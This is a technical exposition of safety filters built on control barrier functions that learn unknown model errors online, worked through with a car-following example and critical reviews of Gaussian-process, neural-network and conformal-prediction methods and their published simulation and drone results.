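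**The gain is too high for the hardware.** If the car starts 0.1 m inside the safe set with an initial parameter error of up to 2 m/s², it needs a gain of 20, and its estimate then crosses its whole range in about 0.06 seconds. Brakes that take half a second to respond cannot keep up, and their delay adds an error that the regressor does not describe. In the log, the estimates jump between their limits and the command oscillates, possibly while h is still positive. The easiest remedy is to start further from the boundary, since doubling the initial distance halves the required gain. Halving the initial parameter error is more effective because it divides the gain by four, and a pretrained module or a brief brake test at a safe distance can often do this.

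## Learning an unknown model error online with error bounds

Parameter estimation needs an error whose shape the designer can write down. Nobody can do that for the turbulent air behind a building or the friction in a worn gearbox, so the machine has to learn δ as a general function of the state. Most methods for doing so follow the same recipe:

1. Predict the error from recent data. Call the prediction δ̂.
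2. Find an error bound E for the prediction, so that δ lies within E of δ̂.
3. Put both into the filter, which then guards against the worst error that remains:

∇h·f̂(x) + ∇h·ĝ(x)u + δ̂ − E ≥ −γh(x).

The true rate of change is then at least −γh + (δ − δ̂) + E, which is never below −γh if the bound holds. If the prediction is poor but the bound is correct, the system stays farther from the safety boundary than it needs to, but it does not violate the constraint.

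Suppose the car on the 3% downhill slope correctly estimates the slope's effect at 0.3 m/s², with an error bound of 0.15 m/s². Then E is 1.8 × 0.15 = 0.27 m/s, and h settles at 0.27 m for γ = 1 per second or 1.35 m for γ = 0.2 per second. Under the robust filter, with its fixed bound of 1 m/s², h settles at 1.26 m and 6.3 m for the same two values of γ.

*Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a safety filter uses a learned prediction of the model error without an error bound. A small neural network learned the error while a simulated robot circled an obstacle. When an unknown force pulled the robot toward the obstacle, learning reduced the time outside the safe set from 95.8% to 46.8%. When the force pushed the robot away, the robot never left the safe set with the ordinary filter, but spent 37.7% of the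 time outside it with the learning filter. When the force alternated between the two directions, learning increased the time outside the safe set from 44.7% to 52.3%. In a trial with a 38 g drone flying past a fan, learning increased that time from 31.1% to 35.3%.

A controller that relies on a prediction that is right only on average brings the machine to the boundary of the safe region, where any error in the wrong direction puts it outside. Better learning makes these violations smaller, but the controller needs a bound on the prediction error to prevent them.

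### Learning only in the interior

The barrier Bayesian linear regression of Brunke and colleagues protects the boundary with a fixed worst-case bound and uses learning only further inside. For a machine with one input, the learned term is

δ̂ = Σ (w_j + v_j u)h^j, with j from 1 to 5.

Bayesian linear regression estimates the weights w_j and v_j from recent measurements of dh/dt and gives a standard deviation for the result. Every term of δ̂ contains a power of h, so δ̂ is zero at h = 0 whatever the weights are.

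The filter keeps the fixed bound δ_max and allows an extra decrease c(h):

∇h·f̂(x) + ∇h·ĝ(x)u + δ̂ − δ_max ≥ −γh − c(h).

Here c(h) is the same sum as δ̂, with every weight replaced by its absolute value and u by its largest magnitude. Like δ̂, it is zero at the boundary, where the condition becomes the robust barrier condition from worst-case design. Inside the set, c(h) ≥ |δ̂|, so the learned terms can only relax the filter. The true dh/dt is never below −γh − 2c(h), which is enough for forward invariance. Wrong weights change how quickly the machine approaches the boundary, but they cannot make it cross as long as δ_max is correct.

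This protection limits how much learning can achieve. The simplest version for the car has a single learned term wh, with δ_max = 1.8 m/s and γ = 1. On a 3% uphill slope the true error is favourable, w is positive, and h settles at 1.26 m instead of the robust filter's 2.34 m. On a 3% downhill slope w is negative and δ̂ and c(h) cancel, so the car stays at the robust filter's 1.26 m even though the learned term shows that the slope is much gentler than the worst case.

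The method mixes in the input of a purely robust filter while the learned estimate is still uncertain. Both inputs satisfy a valid barrier condition, so their mixture is also safe. By contrast, the episodic method of Taylor and colleagues mixed a corrected filter with an uncorrected one that was known to be unsafe.

Brunke and colleagues tested the method on one simulated pendulum. Its true mass was 1 kg, the model's was 0.96 kg, and the fixed bound was 0.5 per second. The controller's task was to swing the pendulum up, and the safe set excluded positions past upright. The method used the robust filter for the first 0.2 seconds and then learned from the most recent 0.2 seconds of data. Without a filter, the pendulum left the safe set. The robust filter kept it in a smaller set, while the learning filter let it move up to the boundary of the safe set.

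A 4% mass error is a mild test. Braking with 10 N·m at 5 rad/s makes δ about −0.17 per second, a third of the assumed bound. The simulation also used perfect state measurements, and its safe set was an ellipse without the tilt that a pendulum needs. When the pendulum is still and near the edge of this set, no torque satisfies a condition with a fixed margin, and the proof assumes that this does not stop the filter.

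### Gaussian processes and the smoothness constant

A filter can reduce the margin at the boundary itself only if its error bound shrinks with data. Gaussian-process regression is the classic way to get such a bound. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the error at one state resembles the error at another. The regression then uses the measurements to compute a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state x. The standard deviation is small near the data and returns to its starting value far from the data, so a filter that uses it keeps a larger margin there.

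The standard deviation describes the uncertainty at one state, but the filter needs a bound that holds wherever the machine goes. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review bounds of the form

|δ(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all states and all times, with probability at least 1 − p.

The best version they give has

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/p)).

R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes, and K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points. B is an upper limit on the error function's norm in the kernel's function space (the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). This norm serves as a smoothness constant because it is large for functions that have large values or vary more sharply than expected for that kernel.

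To see what B does, suppose the car measures the slope's effect 100 times at the same state, with noise of 0.1 m/s² in each reading. Before any data, the standard deviation σ is 1 m/s², and the designer accepts p = 0.1%. The readings reduce σ to 0.01 m/s², and the second part of β is 5.7. With the same data, the error bound is 0.07 m/s² for B = 1, 0.16 m/s² for B = 10 and 0.56 m/s² for B = 50. A common shortcut, β = 2, gives 0.02 m/s², but no proof supports it.

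Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings it predicts to be safe. Their experiments do not involve barrier filters, but the error bound is the same. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb. In their numerical experiments, both this shortcut and too small a B led to safety violations.

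*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from the data instead of relying on a guess. It estimates the norm locally, so that smooth regions are not held to the bound that rough regions need. An estimate that is too low can still make unsafe exploration look safe.

A limit on how fast the error can change between states, called a Lipschitz constant, is easier to justify. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) derives an error bound from this constant and shows that enough well-distributed data can make the bound arbitrarily small. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) adds a way to set the kernel's parameters from prior knowledge of the system. Both papers treat the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process, so a badly chosen kernel can still invalidate the bound. *Gaussian Process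 Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) therefore widens the bound to cover a range of kernel parameters.

Fiedler and colleagues go further and base safety only on the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. They use the Gaussian process to choose what to try next. Road builders limit how quickly a gradient may change, so the slope's effect also changes gradually. If that effect changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per 100 m, a reading of 0.3 m/s² with an error of up to 0.05 m/s² is still accurate to within 0.1 m/s² after another 50 m. An engineer can check both limits against a survey of the road, which is not possible for an RKHS norm.

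All these theorems assume that the model error is a fixed function of the variables used in the regression. For a car without a gradient sensor, a hundred readings from a flat road would give an error bound of 0.07 m/s² around zero, but the true value on the 3% slope would be 0.3 m/s², far outside that bound. The old data would keep the bound narrow around the wrong value, and new data would move the mean toward the true value only slowly. Where the data are sparse, however, the bound can become so wide that no control input satisfies the filter's condition.

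### Deep networks that start untrained

In *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Sweatland, Patil and Dixon (2024) train a deep network during operation, without data collected beforehand. The network Φ(x,θ̂), with current weights θ̂, predicts the unknown part of the dynamics. The method assumes that the effect of the control input is known exactly.

Training requires the rate of change of the state, which sensors rarely provide. The method estimates it with an observer, a small simulated copy of the system that continuously corrects itself toward the measured state. A least-squares rule then adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the observer's estimate. The filter's condition, in the notation used here, is

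∇h·(Φ(x,θ̂) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h·Φ′‖(χ + c₁) ≥ −γh.

Φ′ measures how strongly the output responds to each weight, c₁ covers the error that even ideal weights would leave, and χ bounds the distance between the current and the ideal weights. The proof gives a formula for a bound that decays exponentially to a nonzero floor. This formula can start out very large, so Sweatland and colleagues use

χ = the smaller of Ξ and the decaying bound,

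where Ξ is a fixed limit that the designer supplies. The update rule never lets the weights leave the region that Ξ describes. Until the decaying bound falls below Ξ, the filter is therefore a robust filter around an untrained network, and its safety depends entirely on Ξ and c₁.

A limit on weights is hard to choose and can be very conservative. The network in the car simulation has 122 weights, so if each may be wrong by 1, Ξ has to be √122, or about 11. An error in the output layer's bias, a constant added to the prediction, changes the predicted acceleration by the same amount. In a network with such a bias, the car's margin is at least 1.8 × 11 ≈ 20 m/s, and for γ = 1 the car stays at least 20 m back. A direct limit of 1 m/s² on the unknown acceleration needs a margin of only 1.8 m/s. If the designer has both limits, the filter can safely use whichever gives the smaller margin.

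The convergence proof assumes that the training loss has a single minimum near the ideal weights, which is not generally true of deep networks. The bound also becomes small only if the motion is varied enough to reveal the weights. The published car simulation falls outside the theorem, which requires the initial learning gain to be below a ceiling, because it starts with a gain of 5 and a ceiling of 3. With these settings, the guaranteed rate of convergence is negative for any network with an output bias, since forgetting old data adds at most 0.33 to the rate and the network's sensitivity subtracts at least 1. The fixed limit Ξ is then the only proven protection.

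In the simulation, the follower started 60 m behind a leader driving at 10 m/s and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind it. The ordinary filter settled 3.15 m outside the safe set, a robust filter 8.81 m inside and the network filter 1.27 m inside. Sweatland and colleagues describe the drop from 8.81 m to 1.27 m as an 85.6% reduction in conservatism. The paper's unknown disturbance reaches 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, so the test is weak evidence about real cars. By the paper's equations, a robust filter with 30 m/s² as its bound would settle only about 0.9 m inside. The 85.6% figure therefore depends on a looser bound, whose value the paper does not state.

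The benefit of learning a model is clearer in the second simulation. The system lost all state measurements for two periods of one second each, and the filter used the network to predict the state, with a margin that grew as the prediction aged. Across 50 runs on each of three paths, the system never left the safe set. With a disturbance observer, which estimates only the present error, it was outside for an average of 0.36 seconds, or 18% of the time without measurements. Unlike the observer, a trained network can at least predict the error at the next state.

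### Neural Barriers

In *Neural Barriers* (2026), Pan, Catellani and colleagues add an error bound to their 2025 method. The bound comes from the network's recent errors, so it requires neither a kernel norm nor a limit on network weights.

The learner is a neural differential equation. The software adds the network's output to the known equations of motion, predicts the machine's state at the next sample, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and measured states. This avoids numerical differentiation and works with irregular sampling. Training runs alongside the filter, which solves its optimisation 100 times a second and receives a new network about twice a second.

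The error bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of past errors. Suppose the network has made nine predictions, and the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all ten. The chance that it will be the largest is then 1 in 10, so the largest of the nine past errors is a bound with 90% coverage. This works for any predictor, without a model of the noise.

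It does require the errors to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Errors in a control system are rarely like that, because a gust affects many samples in a row and then passes. Pan and colleagues therefore use a weighted version:

1. When a new network arrives, empty the list of past errors. Fill it with errors on new samples, which the network has not seen in training.
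2. Give the latest error the largest weight, and reduce the weight by a constant factor for each step back in time.
3. Add an infinite error with a weight of 1 to represent the sample still to come.
4. Set the bound D at the level below which the chosen share of the total weight lies, for example 90%.
5. Let the filter guard against any error within D of the prediction in every component of dx/dt.

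The weights make old data matter less, but they do not restore the exact guarantee. If the errors have just grown, the true coverage is below the target until enough new errors arrive. In the simulations, coverage was below the target for about the first 1,000 samples, or 10 seconds, when the network had learned the least. The published algorithm also starts with D = 0, so it has no margin at the first instant.

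The method has no direct measurement of the true error to compare with its prediction, so it calculates the error from the difference between successive states. This brings back the noise that the neural differential equation avoids. With a random error of 1 cm/s in each velocity and 120 samples a second, the calculated acceleration has a random error of 1.7 m/s². On the real drone, the team smoothed both the calculated and the predicted error, so the bound applied to the difference between two smoothed signals and could miss the effect of a short gust.

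The paper also offers a theorem that uses errors in the predicted state and avoids this differencing. It bounds the prediction's error by

(L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q,

where q bounds the error in the predicted state. L_t and L_h are Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned error, and l_t and l_h limit how fast the true and predicted states move. Somebody has to supply a limit on L_t, which describes the unknown dynamics.

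The published theorem and algorithm do not match, because the proof compares state predictions one second apart while the algorithm measures q over a step of 0.01 seconds. Suppose the network's prediction omits a constant push of 0.3 m/s². After one step, the predicted speed is wrong by only 0.003 m/s, so q is 0.003. If the prediction is constant, L_t and L_h are zero, and the formula reduces to 2q, which gives a bound of 0.006 m/s². This is fifty times smaller than the actual error. Repeating the proof for a 0.01-second interval replaces 2q with 2q/0.01 and gives a bound of 0.6 m/s², which contains the error. The problem did not show up in the simulations, probably because the Lipschitz terms were large.

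### The simulated obstacles

The simulated robot tried to follow a circle of 2 m radius inside a spherical obstacle of 3 m radius, so the filter had to intervene constantly. The unknown force pulled the robot toward the centre, pushed it away, or alternated between the two. At the obstacle's surface, the steady forces produced an acceleration of 1.2 m/s², and the alternating force produced up to 3 m/s². The target coverage was 60%, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start.

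The adaptive filters in the comparison learn a few constants from stored data and need a regressor, as described under parameter estimation. Each cell below gives the share of time outside the safe set and the average distance from the obstacle's surface after the first 20 seconds. All values are averages over ten runs.

| Filter, one obstacle | Steady pull | Steady push | Time-varying |
|---|---|---|---|
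| Robust | 0%, 1.63 m | 0%, 3.08 m | 0%, 1.61 m |
| Adaptive, tuned | 0%, 0.00 m | 0%, 0.00 m | 42.5%, 0.05 m |
| Adaptive, high gain | 94.1%, 0.12 m | 0%, 0.16 m | 44.3%, 0.19 m |
| Adaptive, constant regressor | 91.8%, 0.00 m | 0%, 0.01 m | 46.7%, 0.07 m |
| Network, online | 0%, 0.05 m | 0%, 0.06 m | 0%, 0.18 m |
| Network, pretrained | 0%, 0.01 m | 0%, 0.01 m | 0%, 0.12 m |
| Network, online, theorem's bound | 0%, 1.09 m | 0%, 1.43 m | 0%, 2.71 m |
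| Network, pretrained, theorem's bound | 0%, 1.09 m | 0%, 1.43 m | 0%, 2.68 m |

The second set of simulations used several obstacles. Without any unknown force, the average distance there was 0.30 m.

| Filter, several obstacles | Steady pull | Steady push | Time-varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0%, 2.48 m | 0%, 3.65 m | 0%, 1.57 m |
| Adaptive, tuned | 31.9%, 0.32 m | 0%, 0.30 m | 41.4%, 0.34 m |
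| Adaptive, high gain | 42.5%, 0.48 m | 0%, 0.86 m | 14.9%, 0.50 m |
| Adaptive, informed regressor | 0%, 0.31 m | unstable | 0%, 249 m |
| Network, online | 0%, 0.36 m | 0%, 0.36 m | 0%, 0.58 m |
| Network, pretrained | 0%, 0.33 m | 0%, 0.31 m | 0%, 0.43 m |
| Network, online, theorem's bound | 0%, 1.27 m | 0%, 1.82 m | 0%, 3.03 m |
| Network, pretrained, theorem's bound | 0%, 1.27 m | 0%, 1.60 m | 0%, 3.15 m |

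With one obstacle, the tuned adaptive filter did as well as the network under steady forces, as expected, since its regressor has the right form. Under the time-varying force, the filter was outside the safe set 42.5% of the time because it estimates constants and the force kept changing sign, while the online network was never outside. In the 2025 simulation with the same force and no error bound, the online network was outside 52.3% of the time. The two versions of the network used different filter constants, but the error bound is the most likely reason for most of the improvement.

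The theorem's bound cancels the benefit of learning when the force varies. With that bound, the robot stayed 2.71 m from the single obstacle, compared with 1.61 m for the robust filter that learned no model. All the good results come from the bound based on differences between successive states, which is an approximation.

Measured coverage for that bound was 57% to 67% online and 57% to 82% after pretraining. The bound often missed the true error, yet no run left the safe set. One likely reason is that the filter guards against the worst combination of errors in all components, while an actual miss often affects only one component or pushes the robot away from the obstacle. The coverage target does not guarantee this extra safety margin, which depends on the geometry of the task.

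### The wind trial

The hardware test used a 38 g drone and three box fans that produced a wind of 7.6 m/s. The drone followed a figure of eight, taking about 25 seconds per lap, and had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. The target coverage was 90%. The list of past errors held 120 samples, about one second of data, and the software recalculated the bound ten times a second. The filter used the uncorrected model until the first network was ready.

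In this trial, h is the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus 1 m², so h = −0.23 m² means the drone was about 12 cm too close. The results are averages over five flights with each filter.

| Filter | Time outside | Lowest h | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.02 m² | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, state-dependent regressor | 53.14% | −0.11 m² | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive, constant regressor | 53.01% | −0.14 m² | 0.06 m |
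| Online, training from 500 samples | 1.43% | −0.23 m² | 0.18 m |
| Online, training from 2,400 samples | 0.38% | −0.01 m² | 0.16 m |
| Pretrained, first stage | 0.41% | −0.03 m² | 0.14 m |
| Pretrained, second stage | 1.38% | −0.05 m² | 0.12 m |

With the online network, the aircraft spent far less time outside the safe set than with the adaptive filters and flew closer to the obstacles than with the robust filter. But when training began after 500 samples, it also came closer to an obstacle than with any other filter. In that case it spent 1.43% of the 150-second flight, about 2.1 seconds, outside the safe set, compared with 0.6 seconds when training began after 2,400 samples.

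The later start probably helped because the data covered more of the lap. The first 500 samples take 4.2 seconds, a sixth of a lap, so the network could have learned from calm air just before the drone entered the wind. The first 2,400 samples take 20 seconds and cover most of a lap. A fixed number of samples is therefore a poor rule for when to begin. The drone should first fly through the range of conditions it will meet.

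Pretraining did not eliminate safety violations. The network first trained on a 150-second flight under the robust filter, then on another 150 seconds flown under its own filter. The second stage of training brought the drone closer to the obstacles on average and raised the share of time it spent outside the safe set from 0.41% to 1.38%. These measurements contradict the paper's text, which says that the pretrained controller preserved safety throughout the experiment.

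### Why 90% coverage does not protect a whole flight

Pan and colleagues describe their filter as safe with at least the chosen probability, but this holds at most for a single decision. A filter that runs 120 times a second makes 18,000 decisions during a 150-second flight. At 90% coverage, the true error may fall outside the bound in 1,800 of them.

The bound is based on recent errors, so it is most likely to be too small just after conditions change. Its misses therefore cluster, which is more harmful than scattered misses that each last only a moment. In a 25-second lap, the bound could fail for 2.5 seconds every time the drone entered the wind, hold for the rest of the lap, and still achieve exactly 90% coverage.

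Raising the target does not solve the problem. To keep the chance of any miss in a flight below 1% without assumptions about how misses cluster, each decision's miss probability could be at most 0.01/18,000. Conformal prediction would then need at least 1.8 million past errors, or more than four hours of data under unchanged conditions. With the drone's list of 120 errors, any target above 99.2% makes the bound infinite because of the infinite error from step 3.

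The Gaussian-process theorem avoids this weakness because its probability applies to all states and times together, but it requires the constant B and an error function that does not change. Conformal prediction works better when the error function changes, but its guarantee is weaker. Neither method predicts how large the next sudden change will be.

### When the error jumps

The car shows how quickly a sudden change can use up the margin. Its estimate of the slope's effect is 0.3 m/s², the error bound is 0.15 m/s², and for γ = 1 it has settled 0.27 m inside the safe set. The road now steepens, and the true effect jumps to 0.6 m/s². Until the estimate or the bound responds,

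dh/dt = −h + 0.27 − 0.54.

The solution is h(t) = 0.54e^(−t) − 0.27, which reaches zero after 0.69 seconds. Relearning, or at least widening the bound, has to happen before then. For γ = 0.2, the car has 3.5 seconds, but only because it was already keeping 1.35 m of extra distance.

The network is unlikely to adapt in time. The drone's network trained on up to 60 seconds of data, and one second after a jump, almost all of it would still describe the old conditions. The error bound can respond much sooner. With the drone's settings, new errors need to make up about a tenth of the 120 samples, which takes 0.1 seconds, and the next recalculation follows within another 0.1 seconds. At that point h is still 0.17 m and the bound covers the new error of 0.3 m/s², so the car stops short of the boundary. Smoothing the signals would use up some of the remaining time. If the list held ten seconds of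 errors with equal weights, the bound would need a second to respond, and the car would already be past the boundary.

A designer can calculate the distance to keep in reserve. If the slope's effect can jump by at most J and the bound takes a time T to respond, h has to be at least

(1.8J − E)(e^(γT) − 1)/γ

when the jump occurs. Suppose the slope's effect can rise from 0.3 to 1 m/s², so that J is 0.7 m/s². For γ = 1 and T = 0.2 seconds, the car needs 0.22 m, and its 0.27 m is just enough. With T = 0.5 seconds it needs 0.64 m, so the designer has to add 0.37 m to the following distance. The value of J cannot come from the learned model. It has to come from a survey of the road or another physical limit, just like the fixed bound in worst-case design.

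## Keeping a safe input available while data are gathered

Every guarantee so far assumes that the filter's optimisation has a solution. It may have none if the actuators are too weak to produce the input that the condition requires, or if the model is too uncertain for the filter to certify any input. More data would reduce the uncertainty, but a cautious filter allows only gentle manoeuvres, which produce little useful data. An engineer therefore has to plan the data collection and the safety margin together.

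### What the brakes can deliver

Suppose the following car can brake at no more than 2.45 m/s², the limit of Kamaldar's simulated car. With the robust barrier condition and an error margin d_max, the highest closing speed that the brakes can handle at h = 0 is

1.8 × (2.45 − d_max).

With no margin this is 4.41 m/s, and with a margin of 1 m/s² it is 2.61 m/s. With a margin of 2.45 m/s² it is zero, so the car has to match the leader's speed before it reaches the boundary.

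Farther inside the safe set, the condition allows higher closing speeds, because h may fall at up to γh. However, even if some input meets the condition there, none may meet it later. Under full braking, h keeps falling until the closing speed c has dropped to 4.41 m/s, for a total fall of (c − 4.41)²/(2 × 2.45). For a car closing at 10 m/s, h must be at least 6.4 m. If the slope may push the car forward at 1 m/s², only 1.45 m/s² of deceleration is certain, and h must be at least 18.8 m. If the push may reach 2.45 m/s², full braking may not slow the car at all, so no distance is enough.

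In general, if the car can count on a deceleration a behind a leader at constant speed, it can stay in the safe set exactly when

h ≥ 0 for c ≤ 1.8a, and h ≥ (c − 1.8a)²/(2a) for c > 1.8a.

The choice of γ determines whether the filter brakes early enough to respect this limit. The table describes a car that closes at a steady 10 m/s on a level road, with an exact model and full braking whenever the filter has no solution.

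| γ (per second) | h when braking starts | Peak braking required | Result with a limit of 2.45 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 m | 1.1 m/s² | Always feasible |
| 0.5 | 20 m | 1.9 m/s² | Always feasible |
| 1 | 10 m | 2.7 m/s² | No solution for 1.5 s, but h stays positive |
| 2 | 5 m | 3.4 m/s² | Car ends up 2.8 m outside |

With γ = 2, the violation was already unavoidable when the filter first braked, because the car needed 6.4 m to brake and had only 5 m. With γ = 1, the filter reaches a point where no input satisfies its condition, although the car can still stay in the safe set. Emam and colleagues justify their slack variable by cases in which no input satisfies the condition and a violation is inevitable. The γ = 1 case shows that the first can happen without the second, so a log should record them separately.

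A slope that adds the full 1 m/s² raises each required braking value by the same amount, and only the value for γ = 0.2 stays within the limit.

### Choosing γ during operation

A fixed γ of 0.2 keeps the condition feasible in this example, but the car starts braking 50 m inside the safe set. The software can instead choose γ while the car is driving. At regular intervals, it simulates the filtered car with several candidate values and discards any for which h becomes negative or the condition becomes infeasible. It then applies the remaining candidate that gives the fastest progress. Changing γ does not itself endanger the car, provided that γ stays positive and bounded. Each simulation covers only a limited time ahead, so the software needs a newly validated value before that time runs out.

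The simulation has to cover a long enough period. With γ = 1, the required braking does not exceed 2.45 m/s² until 0.85 seconds after the filter starts to act, so software that simulates only half a second would accept this value. At the end of that half second, h is 6.1 m, the car is still closing at 9.5 m/s, and switching to γ = 0.2 would immediately require braking at 4.6 m/s². Lowering γ tightens the condition at the current state, so the software has to do it early, while h is still large.

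When there are many moving obstacles, simulating every candidate may take too long. Several neural networks, trained beforehand on simulated runs, can predict the outcome for each candidate, and the software can reject candidates on which the networks disagree. As before, the networks can agree and still be wrong. Both the simulation and the networks must also include the current error bound in their predictions, or they will validate γ for a car with better brakes than the real one.

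### When uncertainty leaves no solution

In a Gaussian-process filter, the error bound βσ grows with the command if the effect of the command is uncertain. For a machine with one input, the filter requires

estimated dh/dt + γh ≥ βσ(x,u).

Let w be the estimated effect of the command on dh/dt, which is −1.8 s for the car, and let s be the standard deviation of that estimate. As the command grows, the left side can rise in proportion to |w| and the right side rises in proportion to βs. If |w| is larger than βs, a strong enough command in the right direction satisfies the condition. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, proved this for any number of inputs. Their test computes λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

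β²Σ − wwᵀ,

where w is now the list of estimated input effects and Σ is their covariance matrix. If λ is negative, the filter has a solution, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the direction of a safe input.

If λ is positive, a solution may still exist when the machine needs to do very little. The same paper gives the exact condition for these cases. A car in this position can coast safely for now, but it has no certified way to brake when the gap closes.

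The theorem puts no upper limit on a "strong enough" command. Suppose that only the effect of the brakes is uncertain and βs is 0.9 s. Then λ is negative, but the filter can rely on only 0.9 m/s of dh/dt from each 1 m/s² of commanded braking. At the boundary with a closing speed of 4 m/s, it commands 4.4 m/s², far more than the available 2.45 m/s². To keep the command within that limit, βs would have to be below about 0.17 s. An engineer therefore has to check the size of the required input as well as the sign of λ.

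Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that weighed 3,300 kg, twice as much as the filter's model assumed. With the uncorrected model, the filter broke the 1.8-second rule after about 7 seconds. The team used the data from this run, up to the violation, as the first training data. They then did more runs with the Gaussian-process filter, ending each one when the filter had no solution or the car left the safe set. With 95% error bounds, the filter always ran out of solutions before the car left the safe set. After seven runs and 189 data points, the filter completed the full run and kept h at or above zero.

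The training record contains one deliberate violation, followed by runs that ended without a certified input. A simulation can stop at that point and restart with more data, but a car on a road would still be approaching the leader.

### Collecting braking data before they are needed

A later method removes the need for these interrupted runs. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, monitor λ even when the machine is far from the boundary:

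1. Compute λ at the current state from the data collected so far.
2. If λ is below a threshold slightly under zero, apply the input from the Gaussian-process filter.
3. If λ reaches the threshold, apply an input in the backup direction instead. Measure the response and add it to the data.
4. At fixed intervals, also add a measurement of whatever the machine happens to be doing.

For the car, the backup direction is braking. The car taps its brakes while the car ahead is still far away, to gather data on their effect before it needs them.

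Regular measurements alone do not provide this knowledge. In the simulation, the car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a leader at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 24 m/s. Early in the run, the controller called for more speed, so the regular measurements contained little information about braking. With only those measurements, the filter no longer had a solution when the safety condition became active, and the car left the safe set. With the brake tests, h stayed above zero even though the car had no data at the start. A third version started with data on braking and needed no tests.

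The theorem promises that the machine stays in the safe set with at least a chosen probability, for the whole time that its motion is well defined. The promise rests on several assumptions:

- The designer knows the smoothness constant in the Gaussian-process error bound.
- The barrier function is valid for the real machine.
- A backup direction is available at the start, from the model or from a few measurements.
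- New data never reduce the estimated effect of the input to zero or cancel the backup direction.
- The inputs have no limits.

Unlimited inputs matter for tests as well as for emergencies, because the proof relies on a test input large enough to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the slope is known and each measurement of dh/dt has a random error of 0.18 m/s. A single brake test at 0.5 m/s² then estimates the effect of the brakes with a standard error of 0.36 s, a fifth of the effect's true value. A test at 2 m/s² reduces the standard error to 0.09 s. The car would need sixteen of the weaker tests to match that precision, and they would not show whether the brakes behave differently at higher force.

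### Starting without a certified input

Sometimes there is no certified input even at the start. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, treat this as a search for the input that raises h fastest. Whenever the filter has no solution, the controller chooses the input that maximises

estimated dh/dt + error bound.

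The filter normally subtracts the error bound, but here the controller adds it and tries the input with the best plausible outcome. If the result is good, the machine moves away from the boundary. Otherwise, the measurement rules out the outcome the controller was testing for, and it tries the next most promising input. The method comes from bandit algorithms, which look for the best of many uncertain options by trying them.

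The search has to finish before h reaches zero. If h falls at a rate of at most M and the search may need N measurements, the controller takes one at least every h/(MN) seconds. With h = 10 m, M = 15 m/s and N = 1,000, this means one measurement every 0.67 milliseconds.

Capone and colleagues assume a known limit on how fast the state can change and a known smoothness constant, which other Gaussian-process filters also require. The machine must start strictly inside the safe set. At every state considered, some input within the actuator limits must satisfy the barrier condition by a fixed margin, even though the controller has not identified which one. For the car with weak brakes, the safe set must therefore exclude high closing speeds near the boundary. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with at least the chosen probability, the filter regains a solution before the machine reaches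 the boundary.

The published formula underestimates the number of measurements the controller needs. The proof applies a bound on the sum of the squared uncertainties to the sum of the uncertainties themselves, which is larger when the uncertainties are below 1. A standard correction gives a larger but still finite number, so the main idea still holds.

The filter regained a solution after about 6 seconds in the car simulation and about 2 seconds in the quadrotor simulation. The barrier functions stayed positive throughout both. Both simulations took up to 100,000 measurements a second, and the quadrotor's thrust could accelerate it at up to 15,000 m/s², about 1,500 times gravity. These results are therefore weak evidence for machines with ordinary sensors and motors. In repeat simulations from 100 different starting states with a limited sampling rate, some runs failed, though fewer than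 with random test inputs.

With real brakes that take half a second to respond, most of these measurements would be useless because they would show the delay and not the effect of the command. The first command is also dangerous. If the controller has no information about the sign of the input's effect, full throttle and full braking have the same best case, and it may try the throttle first. An engineer who knows which command slows the car should build that into the model.

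*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) uses the same combination of filter and search, and also claims that the method needs neither a prior model nor a backup controller. Most vehicles and aircraft have a backup controller available, and using it is much easier to justify than searching near the boundary.

### Plans that end in a safe state

A backup controller performs a simple, tested manoeuvre that brings the machine to a state where it can remain. For the car, the backup brakes fully until the speeds match, then holds the leader's speed. Before the software accepts a proposed command, it checks that the backup would still work after one time step of that command. If not, it applies the backup immediately. The check can use the braking formula above, with *a* equal to the deceleration the car is sure to have.

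A predictive safety filter searches for a plan instead of relying on one fixed manoeuvre. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes the basic version. At each time step, the filter looks for a sequence of inputs that respects all limits and brings the machine to a terminal safe set, a set of states it is known to be able to stay in. The filter picks the plan whose first input is closest to the proposed input, applies that first input and plans again.

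With an exact model, a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next, because the filter can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one input that keeps the machine in the terminal set. For the car, the states with h at or above zero and closing speeds up to 4.41 m/s form a suitable terminal set. Full braking from a closing speed of 10 m/s takes 2.3 seconds to reach this set, so the plan has to cover at least that long.

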